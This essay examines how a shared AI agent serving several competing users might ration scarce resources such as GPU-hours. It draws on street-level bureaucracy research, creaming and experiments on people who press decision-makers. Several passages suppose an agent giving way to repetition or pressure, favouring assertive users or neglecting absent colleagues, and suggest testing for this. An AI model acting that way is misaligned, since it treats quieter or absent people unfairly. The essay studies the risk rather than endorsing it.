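# Discretion and fairness when one AI agent serves many competing users

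## One agent, many users and people outside the conversation

A shared agent is one AI agent that takes requests from several people and acts on things they share. It is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let it edit files, book meetings, spend money or start jobs on a computer. Its users may share a budget, a calendar, a codebase or the agent's own working time. When there is enough for everyone, serving many people is much like serving one. It becomes difficult when granting one person's request uses up what another needs, or when doing a favour for someone who asks breaks a rule that everyone else has followed.

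The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its instructions. A user is anyone who can make requests to it. A principal is someone the agent acts for and whose instructions carry weight. In an office most users are principals, but a supplier who writes to a firm's purchasing agent is only a user. An absent stakeholder is someone who is affected by a decision but takes no part in the conversation where the agent makes it. These roles overlap, because a user who is silent this week is an absent stakeholder in any decision the agent makes this week that affects them.

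### Where shared agents work at the end of 2026

Shared agents are now ordinary products in workplace chat. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Tag on 23 June 2026 for Slack, a messaging service that groups an organisation's conversations into channels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude per channel that "interacts with everyone" there. Any member can give it a task by tagging it, and administrators can read a log of what it did and who asked. The product is still in public beta.

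Control over a task passes easily from one person to another. In an example from Anthropic's *How it works*, Jordan asks the agent what remains to do before a launch, and four minutes later Sam, who did not start the task, tells it to add some vendor quotes. The agent does both. If Sam had told it to drop half of what Jordan wanted, it would have needed a way to choose between their requests. Permissions determine what the agent can do in a channel, but they don't determine whose work it should do first, because it works through its own accounts and everyone in the channel has the same access through it. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* distinguishes a "single player" assistant, which can use the accounts of the one person it serves, from a "multiplayer" agent, which uses tools that belong to the workspace.

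The members of an organisation also share a budget. According to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, all work in channels draws on one balance that the organisation funds, with a spending limit for each billing period. A team that gives the agent long jobs early in the period leaves less for its colleagues.

*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparable product from OpenAI, agents that a team builds once and then uses together in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's staff built one that reviews employees' requests for software, checks them against approved tools and policies, and recommends what to do next. An employee who wants an unapproved program has a reason to argue with the agent. Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* that OpenAI added a workspace in September 2026 where people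 and AI edit the same documents.

OpenAI piloted ChatGPT in group chats among friends in November 2025, allowing up to 20 people per chat in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025). In *Group chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI recommended them for choosing a restaurant and for settling a debate with "an impartial referee". It later announced in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that nobody could start or join one after 9 July 2026. Claude Tag still works in group messages on Slack. An agent would also serve many competing users if it ran a shop and could grant discounts, or if it scheduled jobs on a computing cluster.

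### A hundred hours a week

For example, a research group might have an agent that divides 100 GPU-hours a week among the group's members. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the chip that does most of the computation in training AI models. This week's situation is as follows.

| Member | Hours needed | Messages to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 6 |
| Ben | 30 | 1 |
| Chloe | 20 | 1 |
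| Dev | 10 | 1 |
| Eve, on fieldwork | 15 | 0 |

The four who have written want 120 hours between them, and Eve's need brings the total to 135. The agent therefore has to ration. Rationing is any way of limiting what people get when demand exceeds supply, including making them wait or work for it.

Suppose the group requires all requests to reach the agent by noon on Monday. This is a standing rule because it exists before any request arrives and applies to everyone. It doesn't set how many hours each person gets, so the agent has discretion, which is room to choose among the outcomes the rules allow. If Eve writes on Tuesday because she had no connection before then, and the agent accepts her request for that reason, it makes an exception, which is a departure from a standing rule for a stated reason.

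Ana's first message gives the size and purpose of her job. Her next five are increasingly urgent but contain nothing new. They are pressure, which means repetition, urgency, emotion, flattery, status or the threat of a complaint, when it adds no fact relevant to the decision. A message saying that her deadline had moved forward would be information, however rudely Ana put it. The distinction matters because an agent that ignored everything in an insistent message would ignore good reasons too.

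The pressure effect is the rate at which an agent grants pressed requests minus the rate at which it grants plain requests with the same facts. If it grants 70% of pressed requests and 50% of plain ones, the effect is 20 percentage points. A tester can measure it with a paired-request test, which sends the agent two versions of the same case that differ in one feature, here Ana's five extra messages.

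### The choice in mathematical form

An assistant with one principal has, in theory, a simple job: give each possible action a number for how well it serves that person, and take the action with the highest number. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, extended this to several principals at once. Written out term by term, the best action $a^*$ is the one with the highest weighted total:

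$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \big[\, w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a) \,\big]$$

Here $a$ is an action, such as a particular division of the hours, and the $N$ users are indexed by $i$. User $i$'s utility, $U_i$, is a number that combines success at the task, protection of private information and fit with the user's preferences. It depends on the action, the user's private context $C_i$ (such as an unannounced deadline) and the user's level of authority $p_i$. The nonnegative weight $w_i$ sets how much a gain to that user counts in the sum.

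The agent may choose only from $\mathcal{F}$, the set of permitted actions. That set depends on $C^{\text{share}}$, the context that users share with the agent under the access rules, and on $\Pi$, an explicit policy. Under the policy's precedence limit, the agent may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority. Under its access limit, the agent may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises. The agent may not breach either limit, however much that would increase the sum.

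Giving one person a slightly higher weight can decide the whole outcome when everything else is in balance. Suppose each member's utility is the number of hours received, up to the number needed, and every weight is 1. Any division among the four who have written then scores 100 as long as it wastes no hours, and the formula gives no ground for choosing between these divisions. If Ana's weight rises to 1.01, the best division gives Ana all 60 hours and leaves 40 for the rest. With utilities that flatten out as hours accumulate, the shift would be gentler but still in Ana's favour.

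Yang and colleagues call the weights "externally specified" and set them by hand in their tests, ranking users strictly by authority in one scenario and weighting them equally in another. They do not recommend the ranking for real use. They think authority should come from explicit policy that others can audit, based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest a decision.

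Existing products give users part of this power. In Claude Tag, the organisation's Owner can write standing instructions at every level, but according to Anthropic's documentation, members can also write them for their own channel. These instructions outrank the agent's memory. Anyone in a channel can add to or correct that memory by talking to the agent, as Anthropic explains in its guidance on what Claude Tag remembers. If the research group used such a product, Ana could ask the agent to remember that her project comes first, and Ben could have the note corrected if he thought to look.

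When nobody sets how much weight each user gets, the model still has to act on some implicit weighting. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may then favour "assertive wording, frequent roles, or superficially dominant narratives". They offer this as a likely consequence of how developers train models, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing. If they are right, each message Ana sends could give her slightly more weight, even though nobody decided that it should.

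The formula also doesn't specify who belongs in the sum. If $N$ is 4, every hour the agent keeps for Eve lowers the score, and 15 hours bring it from 100 down to 85. If $N$ is 5, the same 15 hours don't lower it. The rule of precedence cannot protect her because she has made no request. A clause in the policy could reserve hours for absent members, if someone wrote it in advance. It would also help if the agent looked beyond the messages addressed to it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), Claude Tag uses the wider conversation in a channel to judge when to join in unasked. Such an agent might well come across Eve's fieldwork plan, but it would still need a reason to count her.

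### The street-level bureaucrat

Public service workers faced this kind of choice long before there were AI agents. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public service workers, such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and health workers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do their jobs. Legislators and senior officials set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but a police officer still decides whom to arrest and a teacher decides whom to suspend. Lipsky argued that such decisions, together with the routines workers invent to cope with their jobs, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". By the same reasoning, the research group's policy on computing time is, in effect, whatever its agent does week after week.

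Lipsky thought of discretion as something machines lacked. He wrote that society allows it partly because people do not want "computerized public service" that applies standards rigidly and ignores the individual case. That was a fair description of computers in 1980, but a language model can read Ana's reasons and bend a rule because of them, so his contrast between officials and machines no longer holds.

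Much of the rest of the comparison holds up. Lipsky listed the conditions under which these workers usually operate, starting with a chronic shortage of resources. A legal services lawyer might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients and be actively working on a dozen. Demand also tends to grow to meet supply, as it would if Ben planned a larger experiment as soon as the group bought more hours. Goals are vague or in conflict. For example, "advance the group's research" does not settle whether Ana's paper matters more than Dev's first experiment. This makes performance hard to measure, since counting hours doesn't show how valuable the research was. Street-level workers also often decide in front of the client and then have to deal with the person's reaction, as the agent does when Ana's next message arrives. How people in this position ration their time and leniency is therefore useful evidence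 about what an agent's policy has to guard against.

The comparison is weakest on whose approval counts. Lipsky observed that clients are mostly involuntary (people can't choose a different police force, for example) and that, partly for this reason, workers do not look mainly to clients in deciding how to act. Developers train language models in nearly the opposite way. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Yang and colleagues point out that when the comparisons come from conversations with a single user, the score reflects what an average user considers better. It contains no rule for trading one user off against another, and it leaves out people outside the conversation. The approval of the person asking has therefore shaped the agent far more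 directly than it shapes a welfare officer, though this does not prove that the agent will give way to Ana.

Fatigue is another difference. Lipsky's workers face overload and sometimes danger, and many burn out or lower their expectations of the job. In 1976, about 1,500 of New York City's 25,240 police officers went through official examinations for psychological reasons, including alcoholism. An agent can answer hundreds of messages a day without tiring, but its performance can still decline. In tests by Yang and colleagues, several models protected private information less well as a conversation went on.

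Clients who press an official also take a risk. Lipsky wrote that people can wait their turn and risk neglect, or demand their rights and risk antagonising the worker. Those who protest may become known as troublemakers. Ana risks much less by pressing an agent, which has no bad mood to take out on her. It also takes little effort, since she can write a message in seconds or have another AI system write it. The remaining risk comes from her colleagues, who can see her messages only if she sends them in an open channel. The agent's users therefore have less reason to hold back than clients in a public office, and the operator has to protect quieter users by other means.

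Finally, officials differ. One public housing manager has a soft spot for the elderly, another may not, and an applicant's luck depends partly on who handles the case. A single model that serves a whole organisation may have the same leaning in every conversation, so a slight bias towards insistent people would favour them throughout. The leaning could still vary, because instructions and memory differ between channels. In Claude Tag, Anthropic notes, even two threads in the same channel are separate sessions that do not directly share what they know. Uniformity also makes a bias easier to test for. An operator can start a new session, send the agent Ana's request without the five extra messages, and compare the two answers. A manager can't run the same test on a caseworker, who can't forget an applicant and hear the case afresh.

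## How frontline workers ration time and leniency

Most public services are free, so price doesn't limit demand to what the staff can supply. The research group's computing time is also free to its members. Lipsky argued that agencies that give things away have to ration them, either by limiting the total or by dividing a fixed total among different kinds of people. Much of the rationing he described looks like ordinary office procedure.

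### Lipsky's methods of rationing

The most familiar method is the queue. First come, first served seems fair, and people accept it partly because they can see others waiting too. But it favours those with time to spare, and urgent cases wait as long as ordinary ones unless someone adds a way to put them first, as hospital emergency rooms do. Lipsky's harshest example is the lower criminal court, which typically told fifty to a hundred defendants to appear at the start of the session. They waited for the judge to arrive and then to deal with people from the cells, people whose lawyers had to be elsewhere and cases that needed a police witness. After a day of waiting, a defendant on a minor charge had to consider whether pleading innocent was worth the time.

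Appointments save people from sitting in a waiting room, but some never come back. In one legal services programme, about 40% of eligible clients given an appointment for the following week missed it. Some of their problems may have gone away, but Lipsky thought it equally likely that they couldn't come, were too disorganised to come, or took the delay as a sign that the office wouldn't help. Waiting lists also give staff more discretion. In Boston's public housing, staff could call people out of turn or tell them how to qualify for higher priority.

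A free service can still be hard to use. Working people lose wages when they have to visit an office that opens only during working hours, and an agency that accepts complaints only in writing deters serious complainants as well as frivolous ones. Using a service can also harm a person's dignity or relationships. Women applying for Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then a US cash benefit for poor families, sometimes had to agree in an interview with lawyers to help prosecute their children's father. Many eligible women abandoned the application, often because they feared losing the support the father already gave. Demands for proof have a similar effect. New York City cut its acceptance rate for new welfare cases at seven centres by 17% by scrutinising claims more closely and asking for more documents.

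Agencies also ration by withholding information, since people rarely ask for help they don't know about. In a survey of Detroit residents, barely more than 1% said they needed a lawyer for a domestic matter, yet about 40% of the clients of legal aid and neighbourhood law offices had first come about one. Lipsky argued that needs emerge when an institution signals that it is ready to help, so an agency partly sets its own level of demand. A caseworker can also explain how the system really works to only a few favoured clients, giving them an advantage that won't show up in any record of decisions.

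Routines protect workers from demands that would take time to consider. Boston's housing inspectors had to try more than once to reach a tenant who complained, but they could drop the case after three failed attempts. Some became adept at telephoning when the tenant was unlikely to be home. Even well-meant routines limit what a worker hears. Lipsky reports Carl Hosticka's study of two legal services offices, where lawyers worked through standard intake forms while clients kept trying to tell their stories their own way. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyers interrupted 10.4 times and the clients 3.8 times. A client with an unusual problem would have had trouble getting it on record.

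Screening gives the first decision to receptionists, clerks and secretaries. They tell people where to go, informally judge who should persist, and shield the official who formally decides from pressure. If a receptionist persuades someone to go home, the agency does not count a refusal.

Some workers shield their decisions from pressure by the people affected. Massachusetts required school staff to plan a child's special education with the parents present, and the staff often met privately beforehand to present a united front. Judges sometimes put off announcing a ruling when they expected one side to react strongly. Lipsky understood the motive but worried about the result, because the parents were there to influence the plan. A shared agent faces the same trade-off. If it decided on Ana's hours outside its conversation with her, her five extra messages might count for less, but she would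 have less chance to correct a mistake.

Lipsky saw little incentive for agencies to change any of this. When discouraged people drop out, others take their place, or workers have slightly more time for "the clients who continue to press".

### Creaming

Workers also choose among the people who reach them. Creaming, or cream-skimming, means favouring clients who, in Lipsky's words, "seem most likely to succeed in terms of bureaucratic success criteria". He expected it even where the rules require equal chances or favour people with poor prospects. If a job centre's managers count how many clients find work, its staff have an incentive to spend their time on people who would find work easily.

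Creaming can favor clients who gain little from help, even though it can look like putting help where it does the most good. Let $p_1$ be a client's chance of success with help and $p_0$ the chance without it. A worker who creams picks clients with a high $p_1$, but the benefit of helping is $p_1 - p_0$. Suppose coaching raises one jobseeker's chance of finding work from 85% to 90% and another's from 20% to 50%. The second gains 30 percentage points and the first only 5, but the first is the safer choice for a worker whose performance is measured by the number of successes.

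Workers can't usually observe a client's prospects directly. *Cream‐skimming at the frontline* (2022) argues that they judge clients by their "administrative literacy", roughly the ability to obtain and process the information needed to deal with public bodies. Workers then treat a well-completed form as a sign that a client is likely to succeed, which helps people who are already good at forms.

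Eide defends creaming in *How to Segment Social Services*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. He argues that people in moderate need have serious claims of their own and that able staff want some say in whom they serve. One of his examples is Success Academy, a network of publicly funded but independently run schools in New York that makes heavy demands on parents' time and suspends disruptive pupils. He writes that many of its families want both. His argument is strongest for separate programmes that are open about whom they serve, and much weaker for a worker who quietly picks favourites among people whom a single service has promised to treat alike.

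### Whom workers say they would help

Evidence from experiments with invented clients is mixed on how common creaming is. Guul, Pedersen and Petersen (2021), in *Creaming among Caseworkers*, surveyed 1,595 Danish caseworkers, varying whether the client described to them seemed competent and whether the client seemed motivated. Each quality made caseworkers more willing to spend extra time and effort, and they were most willing when the client had both. Motivation had the larger effect. The preference for competent clients fits creaming well, but the preference for motivated ones is harder to interpret because motivation may suggest either that a person will succeed or that the person has earned help.

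Jilke and Tummers (2018), in *Which Clients are Deserving of Help?*, tried to separate such motives. They showed each of 349 US teachers three pairs of invented pupils who wanted help with a question, and asked which pupil in each pair the teacher would help if there was time for only one. The 2,088 profiles varied independently in gender, effort, class rank and ethnicity, so the researchers could measure the effect of low grades separately from that of laziness.

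| Pupil's description | Compared with | Difference in chance of getting help |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 5% of the class | Top 5% | +34 percentage points |
| Middle of the class | Top 5% | +15 |
| African American | White | +12 |
| Hispanic | White | +9 |
| Neither hard-working nor lazy | Somewhat lazy | +9 |
| Hard-working | Somewhat lazy | +6 |
| Female | Male | +2 (not statistically significant) |

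Teachers had to choose one pupil from each pair, so the average chance of getting help was 50%. If the three class ranks came up equally often, the differences imply that teachers chose about 34% of the top pupils, 49% of the middle pupils and 68% of the bottom pupils, which is the opposite of creaming.

This result may not reflect what teachers do in practice, because the choice was hypothetical and nobody was going to judge these teachers by their pupils' results. The teachers may also have been unusually committed. The researchers emailed 7,500 members of a teachers' association but got only 114 replies, so they recruited most of their respondents through its newsletter. The effect of ethnicity raises a different problem, because two pupils with the same effort and the same rank did not have the same chance of help, whatever the teachers' motive. Jilke and Tummers had predicted this effect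 because they expected teachers to see minority pupils as structurally disadvantaged.

Lundin and Häggblom (2022), researchers at a Swedish government institute for labour market evaluation, tested two decisions in *Deservingness and street-level decision-making*. They ran web surveys at 48 public employment offices in Sweden and randomly assigned each office a version of the case. Everyone in an office received the same version so that colleagues wouldn't discover the experiment by comparing notes.

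In the first experiment, 1,965 officers divided their working time between two jobseekers on a scale from 0 (much more for Anna) to 10 (much more for Boel). Anna's description never changed. Boel was described as either "outgoing, confident and quite active", to represent low need, or "quiet, insecure and quite passive", to represent high need. She had also either resigned from a job she disliked or lost it when the company cut back. The officers' average rating was 5.5 when Boel was quiet and 4.3 when she was confident. Describing her as quiet made officers 25 percentage points more likely to give her more time than Anna. Her reason for leaving the job made almost no difference.

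In the second experiment, 2,262 officers said whether they would send a similar woman on an expensive training course with few places. This time, whether she was quiet or confident made no clear difference, but her reason for being unemployed mattered. About 75% would probably or definitely offer her the course if her employer had gone bankrupt, compared with about 60% if she had resigned.

Lundin and Häggblom had expected both need and blame to matter more for working time, where officers have more discretion, but only need did. They suggest that officers may doubt whether a passive person would do well on the course. Officers may also see someone who resigned as unreliable, which would make them less willing to give her a place but no less willing to spend time on her, because she needs watching. The experiments didn't test these explanations directly. The researchers also acknowledge a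 flaw in the comparison. The bankruptcy version added that the woman had struggled to find work since, so part of the 15-point gap may reflect need.

The result for the quiet jobseeker is encouraging, but it depended on the officers knowing that she was quiet and insecure. In the research group, the agent has only one message from Ben, who may be shy, busy or content. The officers also gave the jobseeker extra time without giving her a better chance of the scarce place. An agent could likewise write Ben a longer and kinder reply than it writes Ana and still give him too few hours.

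### When caseworkers depart from simple rules

These experiments record what workers say they would do. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) examines what homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis actually did between 2007 and 2014, before federal policy required vulnerability scores to be used to set priorities. Its data cover 12,715 households entering the system for the first time, with 34 features for each, such as age, income and calls to a hotline. The paper focuses on emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is more intensive and generally does more to prevent a return to homelessness.

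The researchers first looked for rules of thumb that a busy caseworker might use. For each service, they fitted a short decision tree, a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction of whether a household received the service. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random household that received the service above a random household that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The short trees averaged 0.76 for emergency shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing. A model that combined many trees reached 0.95 and 0.94. Caseworkers were therefore highly consistent, but a few questions couldn't fully capture their decisions.

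Across all the services in the study, the short trees' predictions matched 9,481 of 12,546 decisions, or about 76%. Pokharel and colleagues treated the remaining 3,065 as uses of discretion and looked closely at two groups. Caseworkers gave transitional housing to 688 households for which the trees predicted shelter, and gave shelter to 749 for which the trees predicted transitional housing. For every household, the researchers estimated how much transitional housing would help:

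$$\text{benefit} = \Pr(\text{return to homelessness} \mid \text{shelter}) - \Pr(\text{return to homelessness} \mid \text{transitional housing})$$

They then compared each group's average benefit with the averages of 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households with the same predicted service. The 688 households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had a higher average benefit than any of the random groups. The 749 they moved down were at the 34th percentile, so these households stood to lose no more than a typical group. The caseworkers had never seen these estimates. They seem to have recognised who would gain from the better service, and made room for them without singling out those who would lose most without it.

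This is strong evidence for leaving workers some discretion. It also bears on creaming, because the departures went to households with a large $p_1 - p_0$, which is a better reason to favour them than a high $p_1$ alone. However, both groups scored lower than the random groups on a measure of vulnerability modelled on a questionnaire US agencies later used. Caseworkers mostly gave the most vulnerable households the standard decision. Whether that was right depends on whether the service should do the most good overall or put the worst-off first, which can't be settled from the data.

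The estimated benefits come from a statistical model of past cases, since nobody assigned the services at random. The estimates could be wrong if caseworkers knew something important that the records left out, such as that a client had a relative with a spare room. "Discretion" here also means any decision a short decision tree failed to predict, which could include one a caseworker made because the shelter was full that night.

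Consistent decisions can also be unfair. The tree for transitional housing had different rules for men and women. It predicted a place for men with a monthly income of $666.50 or less if they had called the hotline before or were under 23, but it predicted one for women who headed households only if they were under 19. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that higher rates of problems such as addiction or disability among the men might explain the difference. The role of earlier calls may also point to unfairness, although people who called repeatedly may have been in more trouble.

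Discretion is most justified when the person deciding knows something relevant that the rule leaves out. A caseworker who has talked to a family often does. The research group's agent might too, if it can see that Dev's job is nearly finished or that Ana's last three runs crashed. If it can see only the tone of their messages, it has much less reason to depart from the rule.

### Indifference, enforcement and care

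Discretion can also go wrong slowly, as workers settle into one way of seeing their clients. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka describes this drift in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), drawing on his time as a receptionist at a US anti-poverty agency. He points out that most critics of bureaucracy write from the client's point of view, and he wanted to know how the work looks to the workers. They are supposed to be efficient, fair, respectful and responsive to individual needs. These aims constantly conflict, and keeping all of them in mind is tiring, so workers tend to narrow their attention to some of them.

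Some frontline workers become indifferent. They process cases quickly, keep an emotional distance and stop noticing what is unusual about a person. Others become enforcers, who see their job mainly as protecting the programme from people who break its rules or don't deserve its help. Caregivers devote themselves to helping the client in front of them, even when that means bending rules or keeping everyone else waiting. Each attitude starts from something a good service needs. Zacka thinks it becomes a problem when it crowds out the rest, and that colleagues with different leanings help to keep one another in balance.

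His evidence comes from close observation, so it is better for understanding how the drift happens than for estimating how often. It is still a useful guide to what can go wrong with an agent. A single sentence in an agent's instructions may be enough to make it one-sided, without years of hard cases. If the operator tells it to apply policy strictly and watch for abuse, it may behave like an enforcer. If the operator tells it to be as helpful as possible to the user, it may behave like a caregiver towards whoever is talking to it and overlook Eve, who isn't in the conversation. And if one model serves the whole organisation, there may be no colleague of a different temperament to object.

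### What an agent rations by default

Even if an operator writes nothing about rationing, the agent still rations in some way, because it has to take requests in some order. Suppose it grants hours as messages arrive, first from Ana, then Ben, Chloe and Dev. Ana gets her 60 hours and Ben his 30, but Chloe gets only 10 of the 20 she needs and Dev gets nothing. If the agent instead waited until the Monday deadline and considered all four requests together, the order in which they arrived wouldn't have to matter. The choice of when to allocate hours determines whether Dev can run his experiment, even if nobody thought of it as a policy decision.

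The agent also has to decide when to take someone's word. If it asks for evidence only when a request seems doubtful, its impressions determine who does the extra work. Ana can attach logs from earlier runs, while Dev, who is starting his first experiment, has none. Asking everyone for a written justification wouldn't necessarily be fairer. In the offices Lipsky described, paperwork discouraged people because it took effort. A language model removes most of that effort, so the requirement would mostly burden people who don't think of using one or who feel they should write the justification themselves.

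Differences in effort are harder to see. If Ana's request specifies the software, memory and deadline, the agent might spend ten minutes finding a way to fit her job in overnight. If Chloe's request is vague, the agent might send a one-line reply that no hours are left. An operator who judged the agent by how many requests it completed would reward this uneven effort, just as a placement target rewards a job centre for helping the easiest clients. The log would show one success and one polite refusal, but not that Chloe's request might also have succeeded if the agent had asked a clarifying question.

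The default also covers what the agent tells people. Suppose the agent can make exceptions but mentions this only when someone objects to a refusal. Ana would find out by her second message, but Ben, who wrote once and accepted the answer, would never learn that he could ask for an exception.

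## What people gain by pressing harder

Ben asked once and accepted the answer. How much he loses by this depends on how decision-makers respond when someone asks, asks again or threatens to make trouble. Researchers have studied this in doctors' surgeries, classrooms, airlines and welfare offices. The medical evidence is the most reliable, because researchers could send the same patient to many doctors and change only what the patient asked for.

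### Actors who asked for an antidepressant

Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors posing as patients on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in California and New York State. Some actors portrayed symptoms of major depression, and others portrayed symptoms of adjustment disorder, an excessive reaction to a stressful event such as a divorce. The researchers decided at random whether the actor would ask for a brand of drug, ask about medication in general or ask for nothing.

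The National Institutes of Health's *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* (2005) describes actors who posed as patients and asked doctors for medication. Some asked for Paxil by name and said they had seen a commercial. Others asked in general terms and said a television programme about depression had got them thinking. Doctors suspected an actor in only 13% of visits.

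| What the actor asked for | Given an antidepressant: major depression | Given an antidepressant: adjustment disorder | Offered acceptable care: major depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% | 56% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% | 98% |
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% | 90% |

Requests were assigned at random, so the request caused the large differences between the rows. Each combination of illness and request had only about 50 visits, so small differences mean little.

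For patients with major depression, asking mostly secured care they should have received anyway. The last column counts patients who were offered an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist or another appointment within two weeks. When the actor asked for nothing, 44% of visits ended without any of these, compared with 2% when the actor asked about medication in general.

The extra prescriptions for adjustment disorder are much harder to defend. Kravitz said no evidence supported antidepressants for it, especially when the symptoms were mild and brief and had a clear cause, as they did here. Yet actors who played patients with adjustment disorder and asked for Paxil were more likely to get an antidepressant than those who played seriously depressed patients and made no request (55% against 31%).

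The two kinds of request also affected the doctors' judgement differently. When patients made no request, doctors prescribed 21 percentage points more often for major depression than for adjustment disorder. A general request widened that gap to 37 points, so the drugs went more clearly to the patients likely to benefit. When the actor named Paxil, the gap disappeared. A later study, *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006), may help explain this. It reported that doctors evaluated patients for depression more thoroughly after a general request than after a request for a brand or no request at all. Doctors seem to look harder at a case when the patient makes a request without naming a product they can simply agree to.

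None of these actors begged, repeated themselves or threatened to complain, so the trial measures what a person gains by asking once instead of saying nothing. That is closer to the difference between Ben and Eve than to the difference between Ana and Ben.

Experiments on antibiotics come closer to testing the effect of pressure. CIDRAP's *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing* describes one in which doctors read about a patient with either high or low expectations of getting antibiotics. High expectations made the doctors more willing to prescribe. Both groups put the chance of a bacterial infection at around 40%, so the patient's expectations changed the doctors' decision but not their beliefs about the illness. These were written cases, and a doctor with a real patient in the room may feel more pressure or take more care.

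Asking can also count against people, since a request that persuades one doctor may make another suspicious. In *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, doctors considered a patient with back pain who asked either for oxycodone, an addictive opioid, or for help with pain in general. After the specific request, 21% listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% after the general one. McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) nevertheless found that requests for oxycodone and for Celebrex, another painkiller, substantially changed what doctors prescribed, despite the drawbacks of both drugs.

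### Pupils who kept asking

These experiments keep the person the same and change only the request. In ordinary life, people who press differ from people who don't in education, confidence and much else, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from pressing. Close observation can show how a "no" turns into a "yes", but it can't separate the effect of pressing from the effects of those other differences.

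The sociologist Jessica Calarco spent three years observing a group of pupils at a suburban US elementary school as they moved from third to fifth grade. She visited at least twice a week, for about three hours each time, and interviewed teachers, parents and pupils. In *Help-Seekers and Silent Strugglers*, Calarco (2014) says she focused on white pupils so that she could compare social classes without also comparing ethnic groups. She counted a family as middle-class if at least one parent had both a four-year degree and a professional or white-collar job. Most working-class parents had a high school diploma and a blue-collar or service job.

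During one maths test, a teacher noticed that Jesse, a working-class boy, was frowning, and asked if he was all right. He admitted that he didn't understand question 5. She explained it briefly and moved on, but he kept frowning. Ellen, a middle-class girl, then called the teacher over about the same question and got the same brief answer. Ellen immediately asked a follow-up question, and the teacher squatted beside her and talked her through the problem. Jesse later told Calarco that he hadn't understood the explanation. He blamed himself, because Ellen was smart and had got the question right.

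Parents had taught their children these habits. One middle-class mother told hers that "the answer's always no until you ask". A working-class father told his daughter not to query a puzzling comment on her report card because the teacher probably wouldn't like it. Calarco never saw a teacher tell a pupil off for seeking help, so the working-class children were avoiding a risk that hardly existed at this school. But not asking for help could itself lead to criticism. When two working-class pupils finished a worksheet last because they hadn't understood the instructions, the teacher assumed they weren't working well together and told them so.

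In *Negotiating Opportunities*, Calarco (2018) followed the pupils into middle school and argued that middle-class children also asked for more than was fair or required, and that teachers typically agreed. In an interview with The Society Pages, she gave as examples extensions on assignments, help with correcting answers during tests, and escape from punishment. These pupils kept asking after a teacher had refused, and some brought in their parents. Teachers gave in partly because they feared the consequences of refusing, such as endless emails or a complaint to the principal. By contrast, Metzgar (2018), in *Middle-Class Influence vs. Working-Class Character*, recounts that Jesse lost a homework packet in middle school and accepted a zero.

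This evidence comes from one cohort and doesn't show how many marks or minutes of attention pupils gained by pressing. Ellen may also have gained because she was a stronger pupil and could ask a more precise question. The evidence about the teachers' motives is better, because Calarco asked them why they agreed.

Calarco also noticed that the difference between the social classes shrank when a teacher walked around, looked for signs of trouble and openly invited questions, because working-class pupils were then more willing to ask. She preferred this to teaching every child to press, which she thought would penalise children for being respectful. Teaching Ben, Chloe and Dev to send six messages each would also leave the group with only 100 hours, and it would give the agent more messages to read.

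### Who asks for a regrade and whom airlines answer

A decision-maker who treats every request alike can still produce unequal results if some people ask more often. In *Ask and You Shall Receive*, Li and Zafar (2023) used records from a large US public university to show that men were 18.6% more likely than women to have an instructor change a grade in their favour. Surveys suggested that, among students who asked for regrades, men asked more often than women. In an experiment with real money at stake, men were also willing to pay more for the chance to ask.

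The records can't show whether the men's work deserved more corrections. The experiment is better evidence that men and women differ in how readily they ask, because it put both in the same situation. This difference matters for testing a shared agent, because instructors could have judged every request fairly and still produced much of the gap. A paired-request test of such an instructor would find no pressure effect, since it compares two requests and leaves out everyone who never made one.

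A complaint on social media also has an audience. *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2018) examines more than three million tweets sent to seven major US airlines in 2014 and 2015 and identifies 173,662 that opened a complaint. The airlines answered 46% of these. Customers with more followers were more likely to get an answer, even after the researchers controlled for the airline, the day of the week, how busy the previous hour had been and the complaint's topic.

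Having more followers gave most customers only a modest advantage. A quarter of the complaints came from people with fewer than about 52 followers, and a quarter from people with more than about 608. Going from 52 followers to 608 raised the chance of an answer by an estimated 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Only people with more than about 608 followers got faster answers.

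The estimates imply that using an offensive word lowered a customer's chance of getting an answer by about 10 percentage points, while complaints describing hardship caused by delays were more likely than average to get one. Customers were also less likely to get an answer if they mentioned another company that shared the blame, perhaps because the airline's staff left it to the other company to respond.

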